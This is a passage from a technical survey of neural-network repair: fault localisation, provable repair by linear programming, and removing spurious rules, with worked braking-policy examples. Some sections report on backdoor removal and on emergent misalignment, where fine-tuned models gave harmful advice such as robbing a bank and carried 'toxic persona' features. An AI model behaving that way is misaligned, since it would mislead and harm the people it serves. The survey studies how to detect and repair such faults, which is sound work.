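| Images altered slightly to fool the classifier | 95.00% | 0.48% | 0.66% |
| Racial bias in income predictions | 90.80% | 36.36% | 16.67% |

The top-ranked repairs reduced accuracy by 0.60%, 0.66% and 2.37% respectively. Results on other networks varied more, and removing the same kind of backdoor from a larger classifier reduced its accuracy by 11.3%. The located neurons were also useful with another search method, which reduced unfairness by 87% on average, compared with 78% for CMA-ES, but lost more accuracy.

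The backdoor result is of limited practical use to an engineer because the method needs a clean copy of the network. In these tests, the clean copy was the network from before the attack, so the comparison showed directly what the attack had changed. An engineer with such a copy could often deploy it instead, unless the later training had also added useful behavior. If a network learned a shortcut from its original data, as the braking policy did, a clean version may never have existed.

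### Whether the fault is the best place to patch

All these methods assume that the weights behind a failure are also the best to change. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this assumption on facts stored in language models and found it did not hold.

They located facts by causal tracing. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", a model assigned "Seattle" a probability of 92.3%. When they added random noise to the model's representation of the words "The Space Needle", the probability fell to 0.1%. They then restored the original activations in a few layers at a time and measured how much of the probability came back:

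tracing effect = p(answer | noisy subject, restored activations) − p(answer | noisy subject)

A large tracing effect in a layer means that the layer carries information about the fact. The study then used ROME, a method that rewrites a fact by changing the weights of a single layer, to make the model give a chosen false answer. If localisation were a good guide to where to edit, edits should have worked best in the layers with the largest tracing effects.

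In tests on 652 facts stored in GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, tracing barely helped predict how well an edit would work. In most layers, the tracing effect had almost no correlation with the success of the edit, and in layer 6, ROME's usual target, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13). The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

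ROME's average success score was above 96% in every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In these tests, the choice of layer explained much less of the variation, 58.5% on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. They suggest that a model builds up information over many layers, so an edit in one layer can override what others contribute. That would explain why edits can succeed even in layers where tracing suggests the fact is not stored.

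The braking policy has the same property on a small scale. Raising k from −2 to −0.5 corrects the missed braking, just as raising a does, although neither number encodes the shortcut. Changing k also makes the needless braking harder to fix, because it raises y in that case from 1 to 2.5. A patch can work in several places, with different side effects, and localisation alone does not show which place is best.

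SHARPEN's results seem to contradict this, since its repairs of image classifiers worked only when they changed the top-ranked neurons. The size of the edit may explain the difference. ROME can alter a whole layer's weight matrix, so it can override other layers. In one test SHARPEN worked best when it changed just 20 neurons, and 20 random neurons may have too little influence on the output. Localisation is therefore probably most useful when a repair must be small. Hase and colleagues also tested only short factual prompts, on two models that are small by current standards.

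Knowing exactly where a fault is does not guarantee a repair. In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026), a language model tried to repair an image classifier using the exact location of the two layers that faulty training had changed, but only 13 of its 36 scored repairs passed.

An engineer can therefore treat the ranking as a list of candidates, edit several, and compare the results on inputs not used in the repair. If every search fails, the chosen weights may be the wrong ones to edit, or the search may have missed values that would work. CARE, for instance, stops after at most 100 rounds, and a failed search does not show whether a repair exists. For some networks and specifications, an exact solver can determine this.

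## Repairs that come with a proof

For some kinds of repair, an exact solver either returns new weights that provably meet the specification or proves that no change to the chosen weights can meet it. Most provable methods turn the repair into a linear program, the problem of minimizing a linear function subject to linear inequalities. Standard software solves these efficiently, even with many thousands of unknowns.

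### Solving for the smallest repair

In the braking policy, y = a·relu(v − d) + c·relu(b) + k, with a = 1, c = 3 and k = −2. For a given input, the two ReLUs output fixed numbers, so y is linear in a, c and k. In the missed-braking case (v = 3, d = 2, b = 0), they output 1 and 0, so y = a + k.

An output very close to 0 could change sign when a converter rounds the weights, so the engineer can require a margin of 0.5. Then y must be at least 0.5 where the car should brake and at most −0.5 where it should not.

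Suppose the specification lists the missed braking and also says that the car must not brake at v = d with the light off. The first requirement means raising y from −1 to at least 0.5, and the second means raising it from −2 to no more than −0.5. If Δa, Δc and Δk are the changes to the three numbers, the problem is

minimise |Δa| + |Δc| + |Δk| subject to Δa + Δk ≥ 1.5 and Δk ≤ 1.5

The smallest possible total is 1.5, and either raising a to 2.5 or raising k to −0.5 achieves it. The two repaired policies act differently on some other inputs. At v − d = 0.6 with the light off, the first gives y = −0.5 and does not brake, while the second gives 0.1 and brakes. Either action is acceptable there, so the specification gives no reason to prefer one repair. Both policies still brake needlessly at v = 2, d = 2, b = 1, because the specification does not list that case.

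Listing that failure too adds the inequality Δc + Δk ≤ −1.5. Subtracting it from the first inequality gives Δa − Δc ≥ 3, so a and c must change by at least 3 between them. A total of exactly 3 leaves nothing for k, and with k unchanged, a has to rise by 1.5 and c has to fall by 1.5. The smallest repair is now unique:

y = 2.5·relu(v − d) + 1.5·relu(b) − 2

In this example, three listed inputs happen to be enough to meet the whole specification. With the light off, y is at least 0.5 when v − d is 1 or more, and exactly −2 when v − d is 0 or less. With the light on, the corresponding values are at least 2 and exactly −0.5.

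The light still influences the decision. The car brakes once v − d exceeds 0.8 when the light is off and 0.2 when it is on. The specification allows this because both thresholds lie between 0 and 1. Minimising the change tends to preserve whatever part of a shortcut the specification allows. Setting c to 0 would remove the light's influence but raise the total change to 4.5.

### Separating activations from values

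The output layer is easy to repair because no ReLU comes after it. Suppose the engineer instead changes a constant s inside the distance unit, so that it computes relu(v − d + s), where s starts at 0. For the missed braking, y is relu(1 + s) − 2. This equals s − 1 while the unit is on, but once s falls below −1, the unit switches off and y stays at −2.

With many ReLUs and many inputs, a solver has to check which combinations of units a change would switch on or off. Sotoudeh and Thakur point out that this makes even a single-layer repair NP-hard. An earlier exact method ran for several days and repaired only three inputs of an aircraft network.

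Their method, Provable Repair, avoids the difficulty by keeping two copies of the weights. The first, the activation channel, keeps the original weights and determines which ReLUs are on. The second, the value channel, has the repaired weights and computes the output. Each ReLU in the value channel passes its input on if the matching ReLU in the activation channel is on, and outputs 0 otherwise, regardless of the input's sign. Changing a weight in the value channel therefore cannot switch a ReLU on or off.

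Once the activation pattern is fixed, every layer only multiplies and adds, so the output is linear in the weights of any one layer:

N′(x) = N(x) + Jₓ·Δ

Here Δ lists the changes to that layer's weights, and Jₓ gives the effect of each change on the output for input x. This formula is exact for changes of any size in the two-channel network, but holds only for small changes in an ordinary network. The method repairs one layer at a time because changing weights in two layers at once would multiply unknowns together.

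Each listed input adds inequalities to the linear program. For a classifier, they require the right label's score to be at least as high as every other score. The solver then finds the smallest change Δ to that layer of the value channel that satisfies all the inequalities, or proves that none exists. The method can also repair networks with smooth activation functions on listed inputs, by replacing each function in the value channel with its tangent line.

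Sotoudeh and Thakur tried this on SqueezeNet with up to 752 of the unusually difficult photographs, most of which it misclassified. With all 752, the solver found a repair in seven of the ten layers tested, proved that none existed in two, and ran out of time on the last. The best repair took eight and a half minutes and lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 5.3 percentage points. Fine-tuning on the same photographs also got the network to classify them all correctly, but it took 82 to 153 minutes and lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 13.4 to 15.4 points.

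### From listed inputs to regions

With the two channels, a program can also repair a network on infinitely many inputs at once. The repaired network is still linear within each linear region, and a linear function on a flat-sided shape takes its largest and smallest values at the corners. The program can therefore cut the specified region wherever a ReLU switches on or off, and impose the requirement only at the corners of the pieces.

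The braking policy depends on speed and distance only through v − d. Suppose v − d ranges from −10 to 10. The car must not brake when v − d is between −10 and 0, and must brake when it is between 1 and 10. No ReLU switches inside either range, so it is enough to check the four endpoints with the light on and off, which gives eight corners. The repair with a = 2.5 and c = 1.5 passes at all eight. It is also the smallest repair for the whole region, since the three inputs that determined it are among the corners.

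For the foggy digits, Sotoudeh and Thakur specified 100 lines between clear and foggy images. The ReLUs cut these lines into pieces with 16,024 endpoints in total. Repairing the last layer took 18.4 seconds and guaranteed the right answer at every thickness of fog on all 100 lines. Accuracy on a separate set of foggy digits rose from 19.5% to 65.5%, while accuracy on clear digits fell by 5.9 points.

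Fine-tuning did better on both measures with one choice of settings, gaining 60 points on foggy digits and losing 3.2 on clear ones. With another, it lost 31.4 points on clear digits. Fine-tuning also gave no guarantee for fog thicknesses outside its training sample.

### A network that steers aircraft

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each of its 45 networks takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and both aircraft's speeds. It then scores five advisories, "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right. The system has become a standard test for provable repair because engineers can state its safety requirements as ranges of distance, angle and speed.

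Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired one of these networks, which had 13,350 weights and violated a requirement to give one of two permitted advisories. A linear program cannot express an either-or requirement, so at each corner they required whichever of the two advisories the original network ranked higher. For a network of this size, the available software could cut up only two-dimensional regions, so they repaired ten two-dimensional slices through the full five-dimensional region.

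The repair took 21.2 seconds and changed only the last layer, because the solver proved that changing any other single layer would not work. The repaired network provably meets the requirement at every point on the ten slices. Outside the slices, it corrected 5,176 of 5,466 tested violations, leaving 290, and broke none of 5,466 previously correct decisions. Fine-tuning left 216 violations but broke 650 correct decisions.

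The remaining 290 show the limit of repairing slices. Each slice contains infinitely many situations, but even ten slices have no volume in a five-dimensional region, so the proof leaves out almost all the situations that the original requirement covers.

### Keeping the architecture or adding a patch

A network repaired with two channels needs special software to run, and its output can jump. In the braking policy, setting s to 1.5 in the value channel corrects the missed braking. But with the light off, y jumps from −2 to about −0.5 as v rises past d, because the original unit switches on there.

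*Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) keeps an ordinary network with one set of weights. Its tool, APRNN, adds inequalities that keep each ReLU on or off at each listed input, as it was before the repair. Under these constraints, the output is again linear in the chosen layer's weights. The solver can also change the constants added in all later layers, because they are never multiplied by other unknowns.

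The extra inequalities can rule out a repair that would have worked. Suppose the braking policy must brake at v = 3, d = 2 and not at v = 2, d = 3, both with the light off. If only s can change, braking at the first input requires s to be at least 1.5. The distance unit is off at the second input, and keeping it off requires s to be at most 1, so the linear program has no solution. Yet s = 1.5 would work in the actual network, where y at the second input would be −1.5. Letting k change as well solves the problem, for example with s = 0.5 and k = −1.

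To repair a region, APRNN gives every corner the same activation pattern, so the network is linear across the whole region. The number of corners doubles with each input that can vary, so a box in which 16 pixels vary has 65,536 corners.

*Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (Fu and Li, 2021) presents REASSURE, a method that adds a small patch network and leaves the original weights unchanged. REASSURE builds the patch for the linear region that contains the failing input. One part of the patch detects whether an input is in that region, and the other computes a linear correction, which the patch adds only there. Fu and Li criticise two-channel networks for jumps in their output and object that changing a network's weights can alter its behaviour everywhere.

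To fix the missed braking, a patch could add 1.5 to y wherever v exceeds d and the light is off. It would not change any decision made with the light on, so the needless braking there would need its own patch. Limiting a patch to one region protects correct decisions elsewhere, but it also leaves similar failures there unrepaired.

### Repairing the features instead of the decision

Provable Repair and APRNN usually change the last few layers, which turn the features computed by earlier layers into a decision. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis* that large changes to these layers can disrupt decisions that depend on the same features. Their tool, ProRepair, freezes the last layers and changes the earlier ones.

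ProRepair first looks for a small box of features that the frozen layers would turn into acceptable outputs. It uses a box because the full set of such features, called the preimage of the acceptable outputs, is usually too complicated to compute. The tool starts with a box around the failing input's current features and calculates a lower bound on how well the outputs meet the specification across the box. If the bound does not prove the whole box acceptable, the tool moves the centre to the most promising point in the box and repeats the calculation. It then trains the early layers by gradient descent until the input's features are close enough to the centre of the final box.

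In the braking policy, the features are the outputs of the two ReLUs, which are (1, 0) at the missed braking. The frozen part computes y as the first feature plus three times the second, minus 2. Each box extends 0.1 from its centre in each direction, so the lowest y in the first box is −1.4. Each move raises both features by 0.1, so after four moves the centre is (1.4, 0.4) and the lowest y is 0.2.

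Training would then have to make the light's unit output 0.4 when the light is off. The repair would correct the missed braking by strengthening the false signal from the light. Freezing the last layers preserves any shortcut stored in them along with the good decisions.

For regions of inputs, ProRepair uses a verifier, a program that calculates guaranteed bounds on a network's output. If a ReLU's input z can range from −1 to 3, the verifier can bound its output from above by the line 3(z + 1)/4. At z = 0, this line gives 0.75, but the true output is 0. Splitting the range at 0 removes this error because the ReLU is linear on each side.

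ProRepair alternates between repairing the network and splitting the input region. It uses the bounds to find an input that badly violates the specification, repairs the network at that input, and runs the verifier on the region again. If the proof fails, the tool halves the region along the input variable whose range and effect on the output are largest in combination. It returns a network only when the verifier has proved that the specification holds on every piece, and it stops without a result after 10,000 pieces. Reaching this limit does not show that no repair exists, whereas an unsolvable linear program does.

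Ma and colleagues compared the four methods on a digit classifier with six hidden layers. For each of 15 kinds of corruption, such as fog and blur, they gave each method 100 images that the network misclassified. All four methods corrected every image they were given. The table shows averages over the 15 kinds of corruption.

| Method | Accuracy on clean digits | Accuracy on other corrupted digits | Time |
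|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 96.3% | 75.3% | – |
| Provable Repair | 93.8% | 76.7% | 5.1 s |
| APRNN | 93.4% | 80.3% | 99.8 s |
| REASSURE | 96.3% | 75.4% | 1,921 s |
| ProRepair | 95.6% | 88.1% | 1.6 s |

REASSURE's patches fully preserved accuracy on clean digits but barely helped with other corrupted images. ProRepair helped most with those, probably because a change to the early layers affects the features of every image with the same corruption.

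The difference was larger for regions. When 16 pixels of a digit could vary, APRNN took more than 12,000 seconds on average, while ProRepair took less than a second. APRNN also lowered accuracy by 20 points in one case. On small colour photographs, ProRepair succeeded in all 50 tests with 20 varying inputs and in 41 of 50 with 160.

ProRepair also repaired ACAS Xu networks over a full five-dimensional region. The networks must advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet away and flying at no more than 60 feet per second, while the system's own aircraft is flying at 1,145 feet per second or more. ProRepair repaired all 36 networks that violated this requirement, in 4.4 seconds on average, while APRNN repaired eight. APRNN needed people to divide the region into more than 500 pieces in advance, whereas ProRepair divided it automatically into 22 to 445 pieces.

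Ma and colleagues did not measure side effects of these repairs, such as more frequent bad choices in other situations, because the training and test data for ACAS Xu are not public.

### What the proof covers

A proof shows that a network meets the specification as written, so a mistake in the specification becomes a mistake in the network. ACAS Xu chooses the advisory with the lowest score. Ma and colleagues correctly require "clear of conflict" to score lowest when they describe their experiment, but an earlier example in the same paper reverses the inequality. A repair that met the reversed version would provably give "clear of conflict" the highest score in the situations where it is the right advisory.

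An incomplete specification is harder to notice because nothing in it is false. The first linear program for the braking policy had a correct solution, but the car still braked needlessly behind every lit brake light. Rechecking the proof would not reveal the fault, because the linear program omitted the relevant case.

The proof also does not cover inputs outside the specification. For example, if a faulty sensor reported b = 2 to the repaired braking policy, y would be at least 1 and the car would brake at any distance. The proof covers only single decisions, so showing that a whole run stays safe requires another method, such as model checking.

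A repair can correct every listed input and still severely reduce accuracy on others. In one test, Ma and colleagues used 50 images to remove a backdoor from a traffic-sign classifier. Provable Repair and APRNN both corrected all 50, but accuracy on ordinary signs fell from 97.5% to 23.0% with Provable Repair and 19.8% with APRNN. ProRepair kept it at 97.3%. On another network with the same type of backdoor, the two older methods preserved slightly more accuracy than ProRepair, so the damage depends on the network as well as the method.

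An engineer can confirm a repair for a finite list of inputs by running the network on each one. In that case, the solver's main advantages are that it finds the smallest change and can show when no change to a given layer will work. Testing cannot replace the proof when a repair must hold for a whole region of inputs.

Proofs about regions are also the most limited by network size. According to Ma and colleagues, verifiers that always reach a definite answer handle networks with hundreds of neurons, while those that rely on approximate bounds handle around 100,000. When the team replaced ProRepair's verifier with one that computes cruder bounds, its successes on photographs with 160 varying inputs fell from 41 out of 50 to none.

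Repairs for listed inputs work on much larger networks. Tao and colleagues repaired ResNet152, an image classifier with 152 layers. *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers*, by Nawas, Tao and Thakur, extends the approach to transformers that classify images, with a guarantee for the images in the repair set.

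## Removing a wrong rule the network learned from its data

Some faults are hard to specify as a list of inputs or regions. In Waterbirds, a standard test for shortcuts, a classifier must tell waterbirds from landbirds. Its makers pasted photographs of birds onto scenes of water or land, and only 240 of the 4,795 training images show a bird against the wrong kind of scene. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) report that a classifier trained normally on these images was 98.1% accurate on average but only 74.9% accurate on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. An engineer could list the failing images, but the list would not cover new ones, such as another photograph of a duck in a forest. The repair has to remove the general rule that water in the picture means a waterbird.

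### Exposing the rule

The simplest test for a wrong rule is to change the suspected feature and leave everything else alone. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021) automated this for photographs in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*. One network finds every patch of grass, for example, and another changes its texture. When the grass changed, an image classifier's accuracy on croquet balls fell by 25%, while its accuracy on collies stayed the same. The classifier also relied on dresses to recognise grooms and on roads to recognise racing cars.

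This test works only if somebody suspects the right feature. A sparse autoencoder can supply suspects by splitting a layer's activations x into features:

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x)·vᵢ

Each vᵢ is a fixed direction, b is a constant, and fᵢ(x) measures how strongly feature i is present and is 0 for most features. To see how much a feature matters, a program can set fᵢ to 0 and record the change in some output m, such as the log probability of the right answer. Doing this separately for every feature would take too many runs. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) instead estimates all the changes together from gradients, as −fᵢ · ∂m/∂fᵢ. For more accuracy, it averages the gradient over ten points between the feature's actual value and 0.

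A probe is a small linear classifier that takes a layer's activations as input and shows what information the layer contains. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a coat or dress in the bottom half. Both halves always indicated the same label in training, and the network learned to use only the digit. It got every image wrong in the worst group, where the halves disagreed, yet a probe could still identify the garment with high accuracy, so the network had learned the right feature without using it. The probe was much less successful when the bottom half was a car or truck, which is harder to recognise.

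### Rewriting one association

Santurkar and colleagues remove a rule by editing one layer, using a method that Bau and colleagues had developed for image generators. The method treats the layer as a memory in which each input pattern, or key k, retrieves an output pattern, or value v = Wk, where W is the layer's weight matrix. The engineer supplies an image with the misleading feature, which gives the key k*, and a copy without it, which gives the value v* that the layer should produce. The edit changes W so that k* retrieves v*, while disturbing other associations as little as possible.

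For a fully connected layer, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), the paper that introduced ROME, gives an exact formula:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

C is the sum of kkᵀ over a sample of other keys, so it records which parts of the input tend to be active together. Every row of W changes by a multiple of the same vector, C⁻¹k*, which makes this a rank-one edit.

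The last layer of the braking policy has the weights W = (1, 3), for the distance unit and the light unit, and the policy then subtracts 2. At v = 2, d = 2, the two units output (0, 1) with the light on and (0, 0) with it off. The engineer wants the policy to treat the first case like the second, so k* = (0, 1) and v* = 0. Suppose the sample contains ten states with v − d = 1, and the light is on in nine of them. C then has rows (10, 9) and (9, 9), and its inverse has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 10/9). This gives

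C⁻¹k* = (−1, 10/9)

Λ = (0 − 3) / (10/9) = −2.7

W′ = (1, 3) − 2.7 · (−1, 10/9) = (3.7, 0)

The edit removes the light's weight and transfers most of its effect to the distance unit, because the two units were usually active together. The new policy brakes when v − d exceeds about 0.54, whether or not the light is on, so it meets the whole specification.

The edit depends heavily on C. If the two units had never been active together in the sample, the edit would have set the 3 to 0 and left the 1 unchanged. The car would then brake only when v − d exceeded 2, and would fail to brake in cases where the old policy braked correctly because of the light.

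In one test, Santurkar and colleagues edited a classifier to treat snowy roads like ordinary ones, using a single photograph of a police van with snow texture pasted over the road. The edit reduced errors on real photographs of several other kinds of vehicle in snow, whereas fine-tuning on the same image did not help. The edited network misclassified three more of the 246 ordinary test images containing snow than it had before the edit.

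Another test used CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Household objects with a paper label reading "iPod" were classified as iPods. Editing the model to treat the written word as a blank area corrected all of these errors. Fine-tuning several layers could also correct many of them, but it tended to make the model associate the label with the object in the training image, or to make it worse at recognising real iPods.

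The best layer to edit varies. Santurkar and colleagues chose it by testing edits on separate images, while Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, estimate it before editing. Their program gradually turns the corrupted image into the clean one and measures how much each layer's features contribute to the change in the output. It combines this measurement with the direction in which a rank-one edit would move the layer's weights. The resulting score is meant to predict how much an edit would help, which causal tracing failed to do when Hase and colleagues tested it. One cleaned image can be enough for a repair, since the network already handles the clean version correctly and the edit only has to make it treat the corrupted version the same way.

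### Switching off features a person rejects

A rank-one edit requires the engineer to know which feature is misleading, but SHIFT, a method developed by Marks and colleagues, does not. They tested it on a classifier that reads short biographies and decides whether the subject is a professor or a nurse. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the data had no examples that separated gender from profession.

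SHIFT has four steps:

1. Estimate each sparse feature's effect on the classifier's accuracy and keep the most influential ones. Here there were 67.
2. Have a person read the passages that activate each feature most strongly, along with the words it makes more or less likely, and decide whether it is relevant to the task. The researchers rejected 55, including features that promote words associated with women.
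3. Set the rejected features to 0 whenever the classifier runs.
4. If accuracy has suffered, fine-tune the classifier on the original data with those features still off.

The table shows accuracy on a balanced set of male and female professors and nurses. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, where 50% means no relationship.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
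|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After step 3 | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After step 4 | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT nearly matched the result of training on balanced data without using any such data. The researchers could not do the same with neurons because they could interpret almost none of them. Even when they used the balanced labels to choose 55 neurons to switch off, accuracy on the worst group reached only 41.5%.

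The classifier was built on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and reading 67 features by hand was manageable. The autoencoders also left between 1% and 15% of the variation in the activations unexplained, so a person reviewing the features would miss any part of a rule that lay in this remainder.

### Retraining only the last layer

If examples that break the rule are available, the engineer can remove the rule without interpreting any features. Kirichenko and colleagues train the network normally, then discard its last layer. They train a new one on a small set of images with equal numbers from every group, such as waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water. The rest of the network stays fixed, so the retraining takes minutes even for a large image classifier.

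For the braking policy, this would mean keeping the distance and light units and refitting only the three numbers in the last layer, using recordings in which the light does not predict the right action.

The method depends on earlier layers having learned the right features, and Kirichenko and colleagues found that they often have. When every training image of a bird had the matching background, the classifier scored 38.4% on its worst group. The same network scored 94% when the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey.

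On the standard version of Waterbirds, retraining the last layer raised accuracy on the worst group from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. On a task of recognising blond hair, where blond men made up 1% of the data, accuracy on the worst group rose from 46.9% to 88.3%, while average accuracy fell from 95.3% to 91.3%. These averages weight each group by its share of the training data, where the shortcut usually gives the right answer, so we should expect average accuracy to fall somewhat when a network stops using the shortcut.

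In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found that retraining gave no improvement when the new data had the same group balance as the training data, and helped much more when the balance was better. Earlier researchers had found that retraining could help even when the new data was as unbalanced as the old, which suggested that engineers might not need to label the groups. But two methods that seemed to work without group labels were indirectly balancing the groups, for example by giving more weight to images the network was unsure about. An engineer therefore still needs enough exceptions to the wrong rule, whether or not anyone has labelled them.

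### Subtracting a direction from the weights

A language model's tendency to flatter users is harder to isolate than a reliance on image backgrounds, because flattery may occur in many kinds of conversation and a balanced sample of them all is hard to collect. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* describes contrastive weight steering, a method that needs only a narrow set of examples.

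The researchers have the model answer simple questions twice, once with an instruction to show the trait and once with an instruction to show its opposite. They delete the instructions and fine-tune one copy of the model on each set of answers. If θ is the original set of weights, and θ₊ and θ₋ are those of the flattering and candid copies, the direction for flattery is

w = (θ₊ − θ) − (θ₋ − θ) = θ₊ − θ₋

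The repaired model has weights θ′ = θ − αw, where α sets the strength of the repair.

Subtracting one copy's weight changes from the other's cancels changes unrelated to the trait. Suppose fine-tuning changes two of the weights by 0.4 and 0.3 in the flattering copy, and by −0.2 and 0.3 in the candid one. The second weight changed equally in both, perhaps because both learned to give short answers, so the difference is w = (0.6, 0).

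Activation steering, the main alternative to weight steering, leaves the weights unchanged and adds a direction to the activations each time the model runs. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* reports that weight steering reduced flattery more than activation steering did on questions unlike the training examples, especially in the content of the model's answers rather than just their tone. It worked better too when a model was trained on arithmetic problems in which the user always suggested the right answer, then tested with users who were always wrong. The paper also reports that weight steering could reduce flattery introduced by fine-tuning while keeping the improvement on the task.

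The researchers checked for side effects mainly with multiple-choice tests and compared the method with only one main form of activation steering. They also warn that a direction built from obvious examples may remove only the misbehaviour that people can recognise.

### Broad misbehaviour from narrow training

In emergent misalignment, a wrong rule learned from narrow data affects a model's answers on unrelated subjects. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of insecure code, or of wrong advice in a field such as health or car maintenance. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

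To find the cause, the researchers compared sparse features in the model before and after fine-tuning. They ran both versions on 44 test questions and ranked 2.1 million features by how much their average activation had risen. They then tested 1,000 of these features by adding each one's direction to the original model's activations and checking whether the bad behaviour appeared. Ten had a strong effect, and subtracting them from the fine-tuned models reduced the behaviour.

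The most influential feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Several other features responded to sarcasm. The researchers think the model had learned to imitate such characters from ordinary text before fine-tuning. These characters might give bad car advice, so training the model to give it would also have strengthened the rest of the character.

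The toxic persona feature also worked as an early warning. It became noticeably more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, while the model still passed every behavioural test. The model did not visibly misbehave until 25% to 75% of the data was bad, depending on the subject.

A model trained on insecure code returned almost to normal after 35 small training steps on about 120 examples of secure code, with 0.1% of its answers still rated as misaligned. Training on correct health advice instead worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5%. But on a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours were still above their original level after 180 steps. The model repaired with health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. Training on an unrelated subject may suppress the broader misbehaviour without removing the habit of writing insecure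 code.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four openly available models. Adjusting a single feature could make up to 62% of a normal model's answers misaligned, or return a misaligned model nearly to normal. They also traced the features through a million web documents and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

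### Editing image classifiers on request

*Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming* (Ropinski and Kranz, November 2026) presents a benchmark in which language models make targeted edits to image classifiers without using gradients. Some of the requested edits move a concept, such as a bird species, to another class. Others correct a confusion between two classes or a misclassified group, such as sketches of one kind of object.

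For each request, the editor receives five or eight examples with the desired labels and 64 examples whose predictions should stay the same. It has access to the network's responses to the images, but not to the images themselves. It can change the weights up to eight times before submitting the result. The net score is the success rate on new images minus the rate of side effects, so correcting 80% of the target images while changing the predictions for 10% of the others gives 0.7.

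The two main editors, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 0.63 and 0.60 on normally trained networks. Almost all their edits changed the last layer. Opus's were nearly always rank-one, and roughly of the form

W′ = W + β(e_t − e_y)dᵀ

where y is the old class, t the new one, and d a direction that distinguishes the target images from the rest. The vectors e_t and e_y select the two classes' rows of W. The edit raises the new class's score for images that match d and lowers the old class's score by the same amount.

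Ropinski and Kranz also trained networks to be easier to edit. During training, their method makes a temporary edit of this kind and checks whether it works on other images of the same concept without changing unrelated predictions. It then adjusts all the network's weights to improve the result and discards the edit. This raised the average scores to 0.74 and 0.72, with most of the gain in tasks where normally trained networks were hard to edit. In one set of Waterbirds tests, Opus's edits to normally trained networks were about five times as large as its edits to networks trained with this method.

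None of the training methods prevented a loss of overall accuracy. An editor's first change typically lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, and later changes recovered part of this. The final networks were still 3 to 4 points less accurate than before editing. That is a large loss for one request, and the benchmark did not test successive edits to the same network.

### Whether the rule is really gone

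A network may store the same rule in several places. Suppose the braking policy also reads a second brake light, h, which always matches the first:

y = relu(v − d) + 3·relu(b) + 3·relu(h) − 2

When v = 2, d = 2 and both lights are on, y is 4. Turning off either light alone lowers y to 1, and the car still brakes, so an engineer who tested one light at a time could conclude that the policy ignores both. Removing only the weight for b would also leave the needless braking in place. The engineer would have to change both lights together to find the rule and change both weights to remove it.

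There is some theoretical reason to expect this problem with rank-one edits. *Keys to Robust Edits* (2024) shows that an edit adds a new association to a layer without deleting the old ones. A differently worded question can then retrieve a mixture of the old and new values, so tests that use only the edited wording can overstate an edit's success. Retraining the last layer has a similar weakness because the background features remain in the network. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found on medical data that the method could improve performance on the worst group but left the network susceptible to misleading features.

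Features that remain in the network after a repair can become influential again. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the directions behind the broad misbehaviour are present before the harmful fine-tuning begins, so undoing the fine-tuning does not remove them. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to erase the misbehaviour almost immediately, but once the researchers evened out superficial differences between the good and bad data, they could make the same models misbehave and recover repeatedly.

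Repeated repairs may stop working. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026), one set of safety data lowered a Llama 3.1 model's unsafety score from 0.74 to 0.63 in the first round. After further rounds of harmful and corrective training, the score settled at about 0.77, and neither kind of training changed it much. The model also became slightly less useful over five rounds.

Further training does not inevitably bring out a bad persona, however. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) tested many pairings of harmful and corrective data on several models and found low misalignment after most kinds of corrective training, whether or not the two datasets were related. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. Models usually learned the intended task before they began to misbehave more broadly, and stopping training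 early avoided the problem in most cases while keeping over 90% of task performance.

SHIFT provides the most direct evidence that a removed rule can stay removed. In its fourth step, the classifier was trained again on biographies in which gender predicted profession perfectly, which strongly favored relearning the shortcut. Yet the agreement between its answers and gender fell slightly, from 54.0% to 52.0%. However, the rejected features were still switched off during this training. Last-layer retraining and weight steering don't block the shortcut in this way, so an engineer who uses them has more reason to repeat the original tests whenever the network is trained again.

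## Language-model agents that read and edit weights

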